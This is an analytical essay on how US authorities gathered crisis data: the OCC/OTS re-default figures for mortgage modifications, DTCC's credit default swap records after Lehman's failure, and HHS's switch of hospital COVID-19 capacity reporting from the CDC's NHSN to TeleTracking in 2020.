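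The remaining difference looks real. The states' January figures came from a different set of servicers but, like HOPE NOW's, showed almost equal numbers of closed modifications and closed repayment plans. The subprime specialists seem to have been more willing to modify loans than the big national banks were.

### What counts as a re-default

From September 2008 the OCC published its reports jointly with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions. The joint reports covered 14 companies and 34.6 million loans, more than 60 per cent of all first mortgages. The two agencies said their December 2008 report had the first available data on how borrowers fared after a modification. If most of these borrowers soon stopped paying again, the case for spending public money on modifications would be weak.

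Re-default means falling behind again after a modification, and the measured rate depends on how late a payment has to be and how long after the modification one looks. Evers gave Congress these rates for loans that servicers had modified in the first quarter of 2008:

| Loan counts as re-defaulted when it is | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or more days late, or in foreclosure | 37% | 55% |
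| 60 or more days late, or in foreclosure | 19% | 37% |

A politician could therefore use the same data to say that most modifications had failed within six months or that most had not. About a third of the loans in the 55 per cent figure were less than 60 days late. The industry also had two definitions of "30 days late". Under the mortgage bankers' convention, which the OCC followed, a loan is past due once a payment has gone unpaid for 30 days. Under the OTS's older method, the borrower has to miss a second payment in a row, which generally produces lower delinquency figures.

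The higher federal figure got the attention. On 2 February 2009, twelve attorneys general and three state bank regulators wrote to the heads of the OCC and OTS to object. MPA's *States Urge OCC and OTS to Push for Affordable Mortgage Modifications*, a trade press account of the letter, reports that the states' data, from 13 large non-bank subprime servicers, showed a re-default rate of 25.8 per cent for the same period. It does not say how late a loan had to be to count as a re-default, so the rate cannot be compared precisely with either federal figure. The states maintained that the difference was substantial even after adjusting for how the data were reported. The gap is about 29 percentage points against the higher federal figure and about 11 against the 60-day rate.

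The states' more important objection was that the federal report did not specify how servicers had changed the loans. It counted any change to a loan's contractual terms as a modification, including changes that left the borrower worse off. Servicers often added the missed payments to the balance. A borrower who owes $200,000 and has $10,000 in arrears then owes $210,000, and if the interest rate and remaining term stay the same, the monthly payment rises by 5 per cent. A borrower who could not manage the old payment would be unlikely to manage the new one for long.

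The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Concern About the Misleading Implications of the OTS/OCC Mortgage Metrics Report* (2009), a letter from 15 consumer and civil rights groups, cites an analysis by Alan White, a law professor. White found that as late as November 2008, only 35 per cent of modifications reduced the monthly payment, while 18 per cent left it unchanged and 47 per cent raised it. The letter also cites Credit Suisse, which found that borrowers re-defaulted less than half as often when a servicer cut the interest rate or the principal as they did after other modifications. The groups were campaigning for more modifications, but Credit Suisse was writing for investors, who would want to know when a modification was likely to lose them money.

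The groups also argued that 30 days was too strict a test, because the industry does not normally consider a loan in default until it is 60 to 90 days late. This complaint was weaker, since the agencies had calculated the 60-day rate too. Changing the threshold would not have distinguished modifications that halved payments from those that raised them.

The two regulators who had published the figures disagreed about what the figures meant. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the director of the OTS, John Reich, concluded that modifications could not work, whereas Dugan said only that they had not worked so far. Dugan's reading was safer because the agencies could not tell from their data how the different types of modification had performed, as Evers acknowledged. Their figures showed that six months after modification, 51 per cent of borrowers whose loans the servicer owned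 were at least 30 days late, compared with 61 per cent of those whose loans belonged to private investors. Evers allowed that servicers might have given better terms on their own loans or might have lent more carefully in the first place.

The agencies responded by raising the number of data elements from 64 to 99 and requiring servicers to report each borrower's payment before and after modification. From March 2009 they planned to sort modifications by whether they raised the payment, left it unchanged, cut it by up to 10 per cent or cut it by more, and to give a re-default rate for each group. They planned to add details of the changes themselves, such as a lower interest rate or a longer term, in June. The OCC had been able to compel banks to report since February 2008, but it had taken a year to learn which data it needed to request.

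### The Panel's survey of federal agencies

On 4 February 2009 the Panel's chair, Elizabeth Warren, sent a mortgage survey to eight federal bodies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It asked what they knew about foreclosures, and efforts to prevent them, at the firms they regulated. The Panel called the answers "distressing". No agency could track delinquencies and loss mitigation for more than 60 per cent of the market. Most of the agencies that knew anything relied on the commercial McDash and LoanPerformance databases.

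The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision together had the broadest data. The Federal Reserve appeared to rely entirely on data collected by others. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had studied loan modifications in more detail than any other regulator, but only at IndyMac, the failed lender it was running. The Federal Housing Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs tracked only the loans they insured, about a tenth of the market. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no data on hand about how much the two companies lost in a foreclosure or whether their efforts to avoid foreclosures worked, even though the government had taken control of both companies five months earlier.

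The Panel found several causes. State courts and county clerks had traditionally handled foreclosures, and many kept records that nobody combined. No law required servicers to report how their loans were performing, and no federal regulator had asked Congress for the power to make them. No agency regarded collecting the data as its job. Rivalry made this worse. The states had offered to combine their data with that of the OCC and OTS, but the Panel says the agencies rebuffed them. In early 2008, the 13 servicers reporting to the states had about 57 per cent of the subprime market, and the nine banks reporting to the OCC had 25 per cent. If none reported to both, the combined data would have covered about four-fifths of the market.

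The Panel and the OCC disagreed about why the OCC had expanded its data collection. The Panel wrote that the agencies did so "only following" its survey. Evers said that the agencies decided to expand it after seeing the high re-default rates in December, and that they explained the new requirements to the largest servicers on 7 January 2009. McDash's list of field definitions bears the same date. The Panel sent its letter four weeks later, and the agencies announced the expansion on 13 February. These dates favour the OCC's account. The survey may have hastened the announcement, but it cannot have prompted a change that servicers already knew about. The Panel's broader criticism, that the agencies should have begun collecting these data months or years earlier, does not depend on what prompted the expansion.

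The survey did lead the agencies to release information they already had but had not published. In their reply of 20 February, they gave figures on debt-to-income ratios, negative equity and loan types, all from their end-of-September data. In his testimony to Congress, *TARP Accountability and Oversight* (Neiman 2009), Panel member Richard Neiman noted that negative equity was strongly correlated with default in the survey data. But he thought the data had a serious gap because they lacked borrowers' current incomes, and so might have understated how much affordability mattered.

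Neiman, who had taken a leading part in the Panel's report, was not a neutral judge of the quarrel between the states and the OCC. He was New York's superintendent of banks, and New York's bank regulator had signed the states' letter to the OCC. But the Panel's main finding rested on the agencies' own replies, so readers can accept it without taking the states' side.

### From a reporting duty to a sample of credit files

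The Panel proposed that Congress require every company that services mortgages, bank or not, to report on loan performance, loss mitigation and foreclosures. Federal regulators would have to analyse the data and publish the results. Lenders already filed data on new loans under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so the proposal would have extended reporting to the rest of a loan's life. It would also have covered the servicers that the OCC and OTS did not supervise. The Panel expected the extra cost to be small because lenders already reported late payments to credit bureaus. Four of its five members voted for the report, and Representative Jeb Hensarling voted against.

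Congress adopted part of the Congressional Oversight Panel's proposal in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 1447 required the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to set up a public database of mortgage defaults and foreclosures, but it did not itself impose the general reporting duty on servicers that the Panel had wanted.

The Bureau and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later built the National Mortgage Database, which includes loans from both banks and non-banks. They based it on a random sample of one in twenty first mortgages in the files of Experian, a private credit bureau. That sample is large enough to follow national trends but too small to count foreclosures in a single neighbourhood. The Panel had cited lenders' reports to credit bureaus to show how easily they could report to the government too. Instead, the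 government obtained those reports from Experian, and so came to depend on another private company for data on the whole market.

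## Credit default swap records after the failure of Lehman Brothers

In 2008, a single private database held records of most of the world's credit default swaps. It belonged to the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), a utility owned by major brokerages and other financial firms. DTCC had built it to help those firms pay one another. After Lehman Brothers failed in September, swaps on its debt were rumoured to cost $400 billion. The true figure was about $5 billion, and DTCC took roughly four weeks to publish an estimate close to it.

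### How a credit default swap pays

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower, such as a company or a government, defaults. The contract's notional value is the amount of debt it covers. The buyer does not have to own any of the debt, so people also use swaps to bet on a default.

After a default, dealers usually hold an auction to set a price for the borrower's bonds, and the seller pays the rest of their face value:

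payment = notional value × (1 − auction price)

Lehman's auction set a price of 8.625 cents on the dollar, according to the blog post *Auction Settles $400 Billion Worth of Lehman-Related CDSs* (2008). A swap with a notional value of $10 million therefore paid about $9.14 million.

The gross amount of swaps on a borrower is the sum of their notional values. Much less money changes hands, because dealers both buy and sell protection on the same borrower. Suppose a borrower's bonds become worthless and three banks hold four swaps on it. Bank A sold $100 million of protection to B, and B sold $80 million to A. B also sold $50 million to C, and C sold $40 million to A. The gross amount is $270 million, but after offsetting what the banks owe one another, B pays $20 million to A and $10 million to C.

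| Bank | Owes on swaps it sold | Is owed on swaps it bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | $120m | receives $20m |
| B | $130m | $100m | pays $30m |
| C | $40m | $50m | receives $10m |
| Total | $270m | $270m | $30m changes hands |

The gross amount is $270 million. Under bilateral netting, each pair of banks offsets what they owe each other. A then owes B $20 million, B owes C $50 million and C owes A $40 million, a total of $110 million. Under multilateral netting, all three settle together and B pays $30 million.

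This last figure depends on B being able to pay. If B fails, C still owes A $40 million but does not get the $50 million B owes it. C has to find $40 million instead of receiving $10 million, and then wait to see how much it can recover from B's bankruptcy.

### A registry for payments

In the early 2000s dealers recorded many swaps on paper and fell far behind in confirming them. *Systemic Risk* (Williams 2009), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that in September 2005 the 14 largest dealers had 97,650 confirmations outstanding for more than 30 days. American and European regulators pressed the dealers to automate. DTCC opened its Trade Information Warehouse in November 2006 to keep the official version of each contract, and a year later it began to calculate, net and settle payments centrally. Chris Childs, a DTCC executive, says in *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*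 that the warehouse "wasn't there for the purpose of regulators".

Regulators saw much less of the market. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York collected figures from dealers on confirmation backlogs and trading volumes, but not on how much each firm stood to lose. Bank supervisors could examine the swaps of the banks they oversaw, but not those of hedge funds. A 2000 law prevented the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from requiring firms other than registered broker-dealers to keep or report swap records. SEC officials told the GAO that they received incomplete and inconsistent answers when they requested such records in investigations. Britain's Financial Services Authority had wider powers to collect data but mostly worked jointly with the Americans.

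DTCC's accounts differ on whether regulators could use the warehouse. Childs recalls concern during the crisis that regulators had no access to data on this market. In a later policy statement, DTCC said that it had given totals and records of individual trades to any regulator that asked, but had withheld the parties' names unless the parties consented. Both accounts can be true if regulators could request data but did not receive it regularly.

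### The rumour and the settlement

On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, DTCC stopped automatic swap payments involving two Lehman subsidiaries. Speculation about the cost of the default grew over the following weeks. In mid-October DTCC (2008) announced that it expected net payments of about $6 billion. On 21 October swap sellers paid $5.2 billion, and DTCC published more of the underlying figures.

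| Swaps on Lehman | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rumoured payments | up to $400 billion |
| Notional value in the warehouse | $72 billion |
| Payments due before netting, at the auction price | about $66 billion |
| After bilateral netting | about $21 billion |
| After multilateral netting | $5.2 billion |

The $66 billion comes from applying the auction price to the $72 billion. The use of gross numbers instead of net ones, which Childs blames for the inflated rumours, explains only part of the error, because the gross amount in the warehouse was less than a fifth of $400 billion. Surveys of the market also counted each swap twice, once for each party, but doubling $72 billion gives only $144 billion. The remainder must have come from guesswork or from contracts outside the warehouse. The blog post on the auction also took $400 billion as the gross amount, but it came close to the truth because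 it allowed for netting and estimated that only about 2 per cent, or $8 billion, would change hands.

Unlike the servicers' counts of borrowers helped, DTCC's estimate was soon tested, because firms had to make the payments. Naked Capitalism's *DTCC Claims Lehman Credit Default Swap Worries Overblown* (2008), a blog post published before the settlement, pointed out that netting fails if some sellers cannot pay. In its example, a bank had bought $15 billion of protection on Lehman and sold the same amount, leaving a net position of zero. If hedge funds that could not pay had sold the bank 15 per cent of its protection, it would lose about $2 billion. The arithmetic is sound, and the warehouse did not guarantee payments, but DTCC reported that settlement took place without incident.

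The settlement covered swaps on Lehman's debt, but Lehman had also been a large dealer in swaps on other borrowers. DTCC helped firms remove from the warehouse more than 300,000 positions they had with Lehman. A firm that had bought protection on General Motors from Lehman would have lost that protection and might have had to replace it at a higher price. The $5.2 billion does not include any such cost.

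### Who decided to publish

DTCC itself decided to publish the records, and it consulted the firms whose trades it recorded. DTCC's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) says the first release followed discussions with customers and with the New York Fed, which was looking for ways to calm the markets. Childs says DTCC took the idea to the industry. Neither account mentions an order from a regulator.

Most of the four-week delay came from deciding to publish rather than from calculating the figures. DTCC needed the auction price to calculate the payments, but the warehouse already had records of the $72 billion of contracts on the day of the bankruptcy. Publishing that total immediately would have shown that the registered swaps could not cost close to $400 billion, even without netting.

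The firms that owned DTCC also had a reason to want the figure released, because they faced calls for federal regulation of swaps. In its statement, DTCC disputed the Lehman rumours and also claims about the size of the swaps market and its role in the mortgage crisis. DTCC would have had no obligation to publish the figure if it had been alarming. DTCC says its disclosure calmed the markets, but the United States announced on 14 October that it would put capital into banks, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

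DTCC began regular publication on 4 November, at the Federal Reserve's request and after further consultation with customers. Every Tuesday it posted gross and net amounts for the 1,000 borrowers with the most swaps written on their debt and for all the indices, which are standard baskets of borrowers. On 31 October, the day DTCC announced the plan, sixteen large dealers and three trade groups wrote to Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed. They promised to make the warehouse the "single, centralized source of industry portfolio statistics" for supervisors and the market, according to DTCC's *Effort Underway to Further Safeguard Industry, Address Regulatory Concerns*.

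The first report showed $33.6 trillion of swaps. *DTCC launches weekly CDS update*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, says the most timely figures until then had come from a twice-yearly industry survey. For swaps on single borrowers, the gross amount was $15.4 trillion and the net amount $1.8 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *Lifting the veil* gives the example of Brazil's government debt, on which swaps totaled $147 billion gross and $12.2 billion net. The net amount was the most that sellers could owe after a default, and they would usually pay less because defaulted bonds usually keep some value.

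### The missing contracts and AIG

The warehouse worked best for standard swaps that dealers could confirm electronically. Williams told Congress in March 2009 that the warehouse could not fully capture customised swaps, including those on mortgage-backed securities and collateralised debt obligations. DTCC officials believed it covered a large share of the market but could not be certain, because nobody knew the size of the whole market. Firms took part voluntarily, and no regulator checked the data or could require every firm to report.

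These were the swaps that mattered most at the insurer AIG. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold large amounts of protection on related mortgage debts without buying offsetting protection. Williams does not say whether the warehouse had AIG's own contracts. Many were probably missing, because dealers had promised the Federal Reserve only that they would record tailored swaps there by July 2009, ten months after AIG's rescue.

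The gap also weakens one reassurance in DTCC's October statement, that less than 1 per cent of registered swaps related to particular residential mortgage securities. The database could not fully record customised mortgage swaps, so it would have shown a low share however many existed. By 2010 the warehouse held basic records of customised contracts. DTCC said these made up less than 6 per cent of the contracts in the warehouse, and left them out of its weekly reports. The number of contracts is also a poor measure of risk, because a firm can hold a few very large ones.

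### What netted totals leave out

Even if the records had been complete, the weekly totals would not have warned anyone about AIG, because they were given for each borrower and not for each seller. A net amount of $12 billion on a borrower might mean that forty firms had each sold $300 million of protection or that one firm had sold all of it. The first case would probably be harmless, but the second could ruin the seller and leave its buyers unpaid. A firm might also sell a moderate amount of protection on each of a hundred borrowers, and no single total would show how much it had sold altogether.

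AIG's contracts required it to post collateral (assets that protect the buyer) if its own credit rating fell, whether or not the borrowers it had insured defaulted. When the rating agencies downgraded AIG, these demands for collateral contributed to its cash shortage. The published amounts covered what sellers would owe after a default, so they did not include collateral that a seller might have to post before one.

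Brian Yelvington, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, had taken the first weekly report as evidence that the risks were significant but smaller than many had feared. After AIG's payments to its trading partners became public, he argued in *AIG fallout increases calls for counterparty disclosure*, another article in Risk, that disclosing exposures above a certain size could have drawn attention to AIG's position. These views are compatible because the weekly report described the market as a whole, and he now wanted information about individual firms.

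### From consent to a legal duty

The warehouse held the names of the parties to each registered contract, so a regulator with full access could have added up one firm's positions, but DTCC's consent rule blocked that access. According to Finextra's trade press report *DTCC provides regulators greater access to CDS data*, the problem became public during the Greek debt crisis, when European regulators could not get the data they wanted and considered calling for a rival database in Europe.

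DTCC relented on 23 March 2010 and agreed to supply names to any regulator that made a formal request and affirmed a material interest in the data as part of its duties. DTCC also argued against separate regional databases, which might count a cross-border trade twice or miss it. It had a business interest in this argument, but the earlier surveys had shown that double counting was a real risk.

By then, regulators supervised the warehouse directly. The Global Treasurer's *DTCC Receives Approval for Warehouse to be Member of Fed System* (2010) reports that the Federal Reserve had approved a new DTCC subsidiary to run the warehouse, and that the Fed and New York State's banking department would regulate the subsidiary. This gave officials authority over the warehouse but did not require firms to record their swaps in it.

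The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required firms to report all swaps, including customised ones, to a registered repository or, where none would accept them, to the regulator. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission was given oversight of most swaps, including those on broad credit indices, and the SEC was given oversight of swaps on single borrowers. Both agencies could see the data in the repositories without asking the trading firms for consent.

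The Act also made it harder for repositories to share data with other authorities. Before receiving data, an authority had to agree to keep it confidential and to indemnify both the repository and the American regulator for the costs of any litigation over it. Foreign regulators objected that they often had no legal power to accept such an open-ended liability. European officials had persuaded DTCC to drop its consent rule in March, but Congress added this condition four months later. Congress repealed the indemnity in December 2015, in a transport funding law called the FAST Act, but kept the confidentiality requirement.

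Regulators still relied on DTCC after reporting became compulsory, and DTCC describes itself as the largest recipient of derivatives data from the market and the largest provider of it to regulators. Compulsory reporting also took years to begin. Dealers started reporting index swaps to repositories under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rules at the end of 2012. The SEC's reporting rules for swaps on single borrowers, the kind that firms had written on Lehman, took effect in practice only in November 2021, thirteen years after the bankruptcy.

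## Hospital capacity data and the TeleTracking contract

In March 2020, nobody had a complete count of American hospital beds. Each hospital knew how many of its beds were free and how many ventilators were in use, and some states collected these numbers. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) needed them for the whole country, along with figures on staff, masks and gowns, to decide where to send supplies and medical teams. It first asked hospitals to report to an existing federal system, and within two weeks it had also hired a company, TeleTracking Technologies, to collect the same data. In July, as infections surged in the South, HHS told hospitals to stop reporting these data through the federal system.

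### Why the existing system fell short

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an agency within HHS, runs the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), which hospitals have used since 2005 to report infections that patients catch during treatment. On 29 March 2020, Vice President Mike Pence asked hospitals to start reporting on beds and COVID-19 patients too, through a new NHSN module. A 2006 law had already required HHS to set up a national network for sharing health information in emergencies, but the department had made little progress by 2017, according to GAO's *COVID-19: HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021).

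When HHS announced the July change, it said that about 85 per cent of hospitals had sent data through NHSN, according to a letter in which three Democratic leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2020) asked GAO to investigate. HHS told GAO that the data were incomplete. Both statements could be true, because a hospital might report but miss many days. HHS's 2020 table *COVID-19 Hospital Reporting* shows that in the week of 6 July, the last full week before the change, 86 per cent of hospitals reported at least once but only 61 per cent reported every day. The daily figure matters more to anyone sending help, because a bed that is free on Monday may be full by Wednesday.

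HHS also thought NHSN was too slow to change. The White House task force told CDC to add questions about remdesivir, an antiviral drug, within four days. CDC answered that it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires an agency to take steps such as inviting comments on the burden before it collects information from more than ten members of the public. CDC's objection was therefore about legal procedure, not software. HHS did not invite comments on its own replacement system until September, five months after it began using that system to collect data. GAO does not explain why the procedure delayed the change to NHSN but not the replacement system.

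### Five routes into HHS Protect

HHS launched its replacement, HHS Protect, on 10 April 2020. It was a platform that combined more than 200 sets of data from governments and industry, covering testing, supply chains and state policies as well as hospitals. Hospital data could reach it in five ways:

- A state or state hospital association could report for its hospitals.
- A hospital could enter its figures in TeleTracking's portal.
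- It could keep reporting to NHSN.
- It could authorise its own software supplier to send the data.
- It could publish the data on its website in a standard format.

HHS offered the choice because some states were already collecting these figures, and hospitals there would otherwise have had to report them twice. It certified each state's system before accepting its reports, and 32 states had been certified by April 2021. By June 2021, only a few hospitals were reporting through their software suppliers, and none were publishing their figures online.

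TeleTracking gathered data from hospitals, while Palantir supplied the software that ran HHS Protect. Palantir won HHS contracts worth about $25 million for this work in April 2020. Neither company produced the bed counts itself, so HHS depended on them only to collect and combine the data.

### How TeleTracking got the contract

TeleTracking, based in Pittsburgh, sells hospitals software for managing beds and patient transfers. HHS agreed to pay it $10.2 million for six months. According to NPR's *HHS Renews $10.2 Million Contract For Controversial COVID-19 Data Tracking Company*, TeleTracking had never done this sort of data collection before. The company sent a demonstration to HHS's emergency preparedness office on 23 or 24 March and presented its product to officials by conference call on 27 March. On 30 March, according to documents NPR obtained, a senior official, Bryan Shuy, told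 people that TeleTracking had the contract.

That would date the decision to about 30 March, but the House committee's letter dates the award to 6 April. Officials may have chosen the company in March and signed the contract in April. HHS did not make Shuy available to explain.

The department also changed its account of the process, saying first that it had awarded the contract without bids and then that it had held a competition. It would not name the other bidders, and NPR could not find any company that had known about the contract. ProPublica's *How Many People in the US Are Hospitalized With COVID-19* cites earlier NPR reporting that HHS had approached TeleTracking directly, using a procedure more common for innovative scientific research. HHS called this a "common mechanism" for areas of research interest. A general call for research proposals can count as a competition even if only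 one firm offers what the agency wants, which might explain both of HHS's descriptions. The department would not have learned from such a call whether another firm could do the job better or for less.

HHS later used an option to extend the contract by six months, to the end of March 2021, for another $10.2 million. Congressional committees were by then investigating the award. HHS said it still needed the data, and replacing TeleTracking would have meant asking hospitals to change systems again.

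### Five days to change systems

On Friday 10 July, HHS issued guidance that hospitals could no longer report through NHSN from the following Wednesday. Jercich reports in *CDC analysis raises questions about HHS COVID-19 patient data tracking system* that some hospital systems had only two days' notice. Hospitals that had been using NHSN had to learn TeleTracking's portal or report through a certified state, and also answer new questions. CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told Congress on 31 July that his agency had played no part in the decision and he had heard about it only afterwards.

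CDC took down its public hospital dashboards almost at once, on 15 July, and restored them about 24 hours later, according to *HHS Issues New COVID-19 Reporting Guidance to Hospitals, Drawing Criticism*, a briefing by the professional firm Manatt. The dashboards had shown that more than 70 per cent of intensive care beds were full in some states, including Texas and Arizona. ProPublica's *Out of View* (2020) explains that some experts had used that level to judge whether businesses could safely reopen. HHS promised daily updates on its own site, but in late July Alabama Public Radio reported that the site's state estimates dated from 21 July and its map of occupied beds from 23 July.

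States also lost data. The switch took down the Missouri Hospital Association's state dashboard, which relied on the reports hospitals had been sending to CDC. Idaho and South Carolina had temporary blackouts, and Texas warned that its figures were incomplete just as its COVID-19 hospitalisations were peaking. Dave Dillon, the Missouri association's spokesman, thought HHS might eventually produce "a fantastic data product" but called the rollout a catastrophe. He suggested that the department could have run both systems side by side for a while, as organisations often do with large technology projects.

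Hospitals could not easily refuse, because HHS had tied supplies of remdesivir to reporting, and it was one of the few drugs that had shown promise in severe cases by then. In May, HHS had asked hospitals for data to guide the drug's distribution, and had cancelled one of its deadlines on the day it fell due. In its July guidance, quoted by the Coalition for Healthcare Communication, HHS called daily reporting "the only mechanism used for the distribution calculations". Under the final formula, each state's allocation depended on its share of the confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients that hospitals reported over seven days.

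A state with 5,000 of the country's 100,000 patients, for example, should receive 5 per cent of the remdesivir. If its hospitals report only half of their patients, the national total falls to 97,500 and the state's share to 2.6 per cent, about half of what its patients need. The formula also rewarded hospitals for counting doubtful cases as suspected COVID-19. The federal government stopped allocating the drug after 30 September, when its agreement with the manufacturer ended.

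HHS said it made the switch because NHSN was incomplete, slow to change and out of date, and the department needed current figures to distribute supplies. The House Democrats thought the administration was trying to sideline CDC and feared that officials could manipulate the data to hide how bad the pandemic was. Past and present members of CDC's advisory committee on infection control warned that dropping NHSN would damage the data's integrity.

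The warning about data quality proved better founded than the fear of manipulation. That fear was reasonable, since CDC had been excluded from the decision, but the early figures do not support it. On 31 July HHS's data showed more than 70,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer group that compiled state figures, had counted about 56,000 the day before. An administration trying to hide the severity of the pandemic would probably not have published the higher number.

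### Whether reporting improved

HHS said that coverage had improved greatly since the switch. Its weekly table makes it possible to test this on several measures.

| Week of | Reported at least once | Reported on an average day | Reported every day | Reported all required data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2020 | 86% | 69% | 61% | not given |
| 13 July | 93% | 80% | 59% | not given |
| 20 July | 92% | 85% | 72% | not given |
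| 24 August | 95% | 92% | 85% | not given |
| 12 October | 97% | 95% | 89% | 52% |
| 2 November | 99% | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| 30 November | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Daily reporting fell slightly in the week of the change and then rose quickly. Most of the increase came before 2 September, when reporting became a condition of participation in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. A hospital that breaks such a condition can lose its payments from both. HHS officials correctly told GAO that reporting rose after the new rule, but hospitals had less room for improvement by then.

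The rule probably did more for completeness. In mid-October, 89 per cent of hospitals reported every day, but only about half were filling in everything. That month the head of the Medicare agency, Seema Verma, announced that hospitals that failed to comply could be expelled from Medicare and Medicaid, and by the end of November 95 per cent were sending complete data. HHS was also explaining its definitions better by then, so the threat may not account for all of the improvement.

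The table is weaker evidence that TeleTracking's system was better than NHSN. It has only one week from before the switch, and HHS wrote in its introduction that reporting had been increasing every month since late March, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. HHS also counted a hospital as reporting if it sent a single item in a week, and left out psychiatric, rehabilitation and veterans' hospitals. The row for the week of 23 November cannot be right, because it gives 93 per cent of hospitals reporting on an average day and 97 per cent reporting every day. The average cannot be lower than the share that reported on all seven days.

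Still, HHS was right that coverage had improved. By June 2021, at least 95 per cent of hospitals in every state were sending some data, except in Colorado (93.4 per cent) and Alaska (87.5 per cent).

### Two federal answers for the same beds

HHS's counts of people in hospital with COVID-19 sometimes differed widely from the states' own. At the end of July 2020, New York State reported fewer than 600, while HHS reported about 1,800. Louisiana reported more than 1,500, while HHS reported fewer than 700. HHS included suspected cases, which could explain its higher figure for New York but not its lower one for Louisiana, where hospitals missing from the federal count are a more likely cause. CDC had published estimates that adjusted for hospitals that did not report, but HHS's daily file only added up the figures from those that did.

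HHS later filled some gaps with each hospital's most recent report from the previous four days, according to its *COVID-19 Reported Patient Impact and Hospital Capacity by State Timeseries*. Hospitals that missed a weekend of reporting stayed in the total, but their figures could be several days old during a surge.

The COVID Tracking Project followed the federal data closely. In August, Glassman and Ladyzhets (2020), in *Hospitalization Data Reported by the HHS vs. the States*, found contradictions that suggested the federal data was still unreliable, and saw problems in the states' data too. By December the project had changed its view and judged that the federal figures for current COVID-19 patients and new admissions had stabilised and largely agreed with the states' figures, after allowing for different definitions and reporting times.

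An investigation by the journal *Science* late that year reached a much harsher conclusion. It obtained an internal CDC analysis in which HHS Protect's figures differed from state data by more than 20 per cent in 30 states. HHS told the journal that state numbers would always be lower, because hospitals faced no penalty for failing to report to a state. In CDC's analysis, state numbers were consistently lower in 14 states, but in another 27 they were sometimes lower and sometimes higher. HHS's explanation did not fit that pattern, although CDC was not a neutral judge, having lost control of the hospital data in July.

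*Science* also compared HHS Protect with a second federal system, run by HHS's own emergency preparedness office. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS COVID-19 data often diverges with state data* reports that, for 16 November, HHS Protect showed 71 per cent of Wisconsin's hospital beds full, while the other system showed 91 per cent. An official relying on the lower figure might send no help to a state whose hospitals were nearly full.

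Differing definitions may account for part of the gap. When HHS Protect opened in April, it had no data dictionary defining each item. Officials in one state told GAO that 80 per cent of hospitals' questions concerned definitions, such as what counted as an intensive care bed. In another state, hospitals did not know whether to include nursery beds. HHS eventually told hospitals to count emergency, observation and nursery beds along with the rest. If a hospital has 91 of its 100 ordinary beds full and adds 28 empty beds of other kinds to the count, its occupancy falls from 91 to 71 per cent. Nobody has shown that this happened in Wisconsin, but two systems that counted beds differently could easily disagree by that much.

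The difference between counting patients and measuring occupancy may help explain why the COVID Tracking Project and *Science* reached such different verdicts. The project looked mainly at COVID-19 patients, whom a hospital can count fairly directly. Occupancy also requires a count of staffed beds, which kept changing as hospitals opened new wards and converted ordinary beds to intensive care. The patient counts were probably good enough to use by December, but the figures for free beds still needed checking.

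On 7 December HHS began publishing data for individual hospitals. The COVID Tracking Project's *Hospital facilities* notes that the data included the share of beds in use, which states had not provided. Publication also helped improve the data's quality, because outsiders could compare a hospital's entry with what they knew locally. HHS told GAO that it had corrected one state's bed figures after members of the public pointed out an error.

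### Who used the figures

HHS used the data to look for shortages of staff, beds and equipment. From October 2020, federal teams searched the hospitals' reports for warning signs and then checked with the state. By June 2021 they had flagged about 2,600 possible shortages. States resolved about 1,500 of these themselves after an alert, about 100 needed federal medical teams or supplies, and the other 1,000 or so needed no action. One state told GAO that its shortages were over by the time HHS called. Another said the system raised false alarms because it did not count supplies shared among hospitals in the same group.

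The three states that GAO interviewed, Florida, Iowa and New Jersey, all relied on their own data. One had an automatic feed from hospitals that updated every ten minutes. That state also asked hospitals how many beds were available, which its officials found more useful than HHS's question about how many were in use. Epidemiologists' associations said their members needed more detail than HHS Protect offered.

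These interviews probably understate the value of the federal system. GAO chose its states from those that HHS had certified to report for their hospitals, and such states were more likely to have good systems of their own. HHS said that at least five other states relied on HHS Protect and that the system had several hundred users elsewhere. HHS cited these users' password reset requests, among other evidence, to show that they were active.

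By June 2021 HHS was asking hospitals 116 questions, some of them optional, and required answers to more than 52 of them every day. HHS estimated that reporting took each hospital an hour and a half a day, or about 550 hours a year, which is more than a quarter of a full-time job. Hospitals and software companies replied that it took longer, because several people might have to pull the numbers from different systems. Small rural hospitals had the most trouble, since some had nobody available to report at weekends.

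### Missing security checks

HHS's inspector general found in *HHS Did Not Ensure Foundational Cybersecurity Controls Were in Place* (2023) that the department had launched HHS Protect without first completing a privacy assessment, a risk assessment, a security plan or a plan for outages. The department had also relied on TeleTracking's cloud service without first completing the government's standard security review of it. The findings concern missing checks, not a known breach. HHS had used the data for important decisions without knowing how easily someone could disrupt or tamper with the systems.

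The finding came too late to change much. The inspector general withdrew the first version of the report in August 2022 because some of its statements about TeleTracking were inaccurate, and reissued it in December 2023. By then HHS no longer had a contract for TeleTracking's service and had moved HHS Protect to CDC. In May 2025, HHS OIG closed its two recommendations about HHS Protect's own security, although HHS had not carried them out. The department did adopt a procedure for approving emergency systems, which requires staff to finish a minimum set of security checks before a system goes live. This procedure would have addressed the original fault if it had existed in 2020.

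### The return to NHSN

HHS moved hospital reporting back to NHSN in December 2022, about two and a half years after removing it. The Medicare condition stayed in force, so hospitals still had to report. Starting in June 2023, HHS checked their compliance over 28-day periods, according to its *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Report*.

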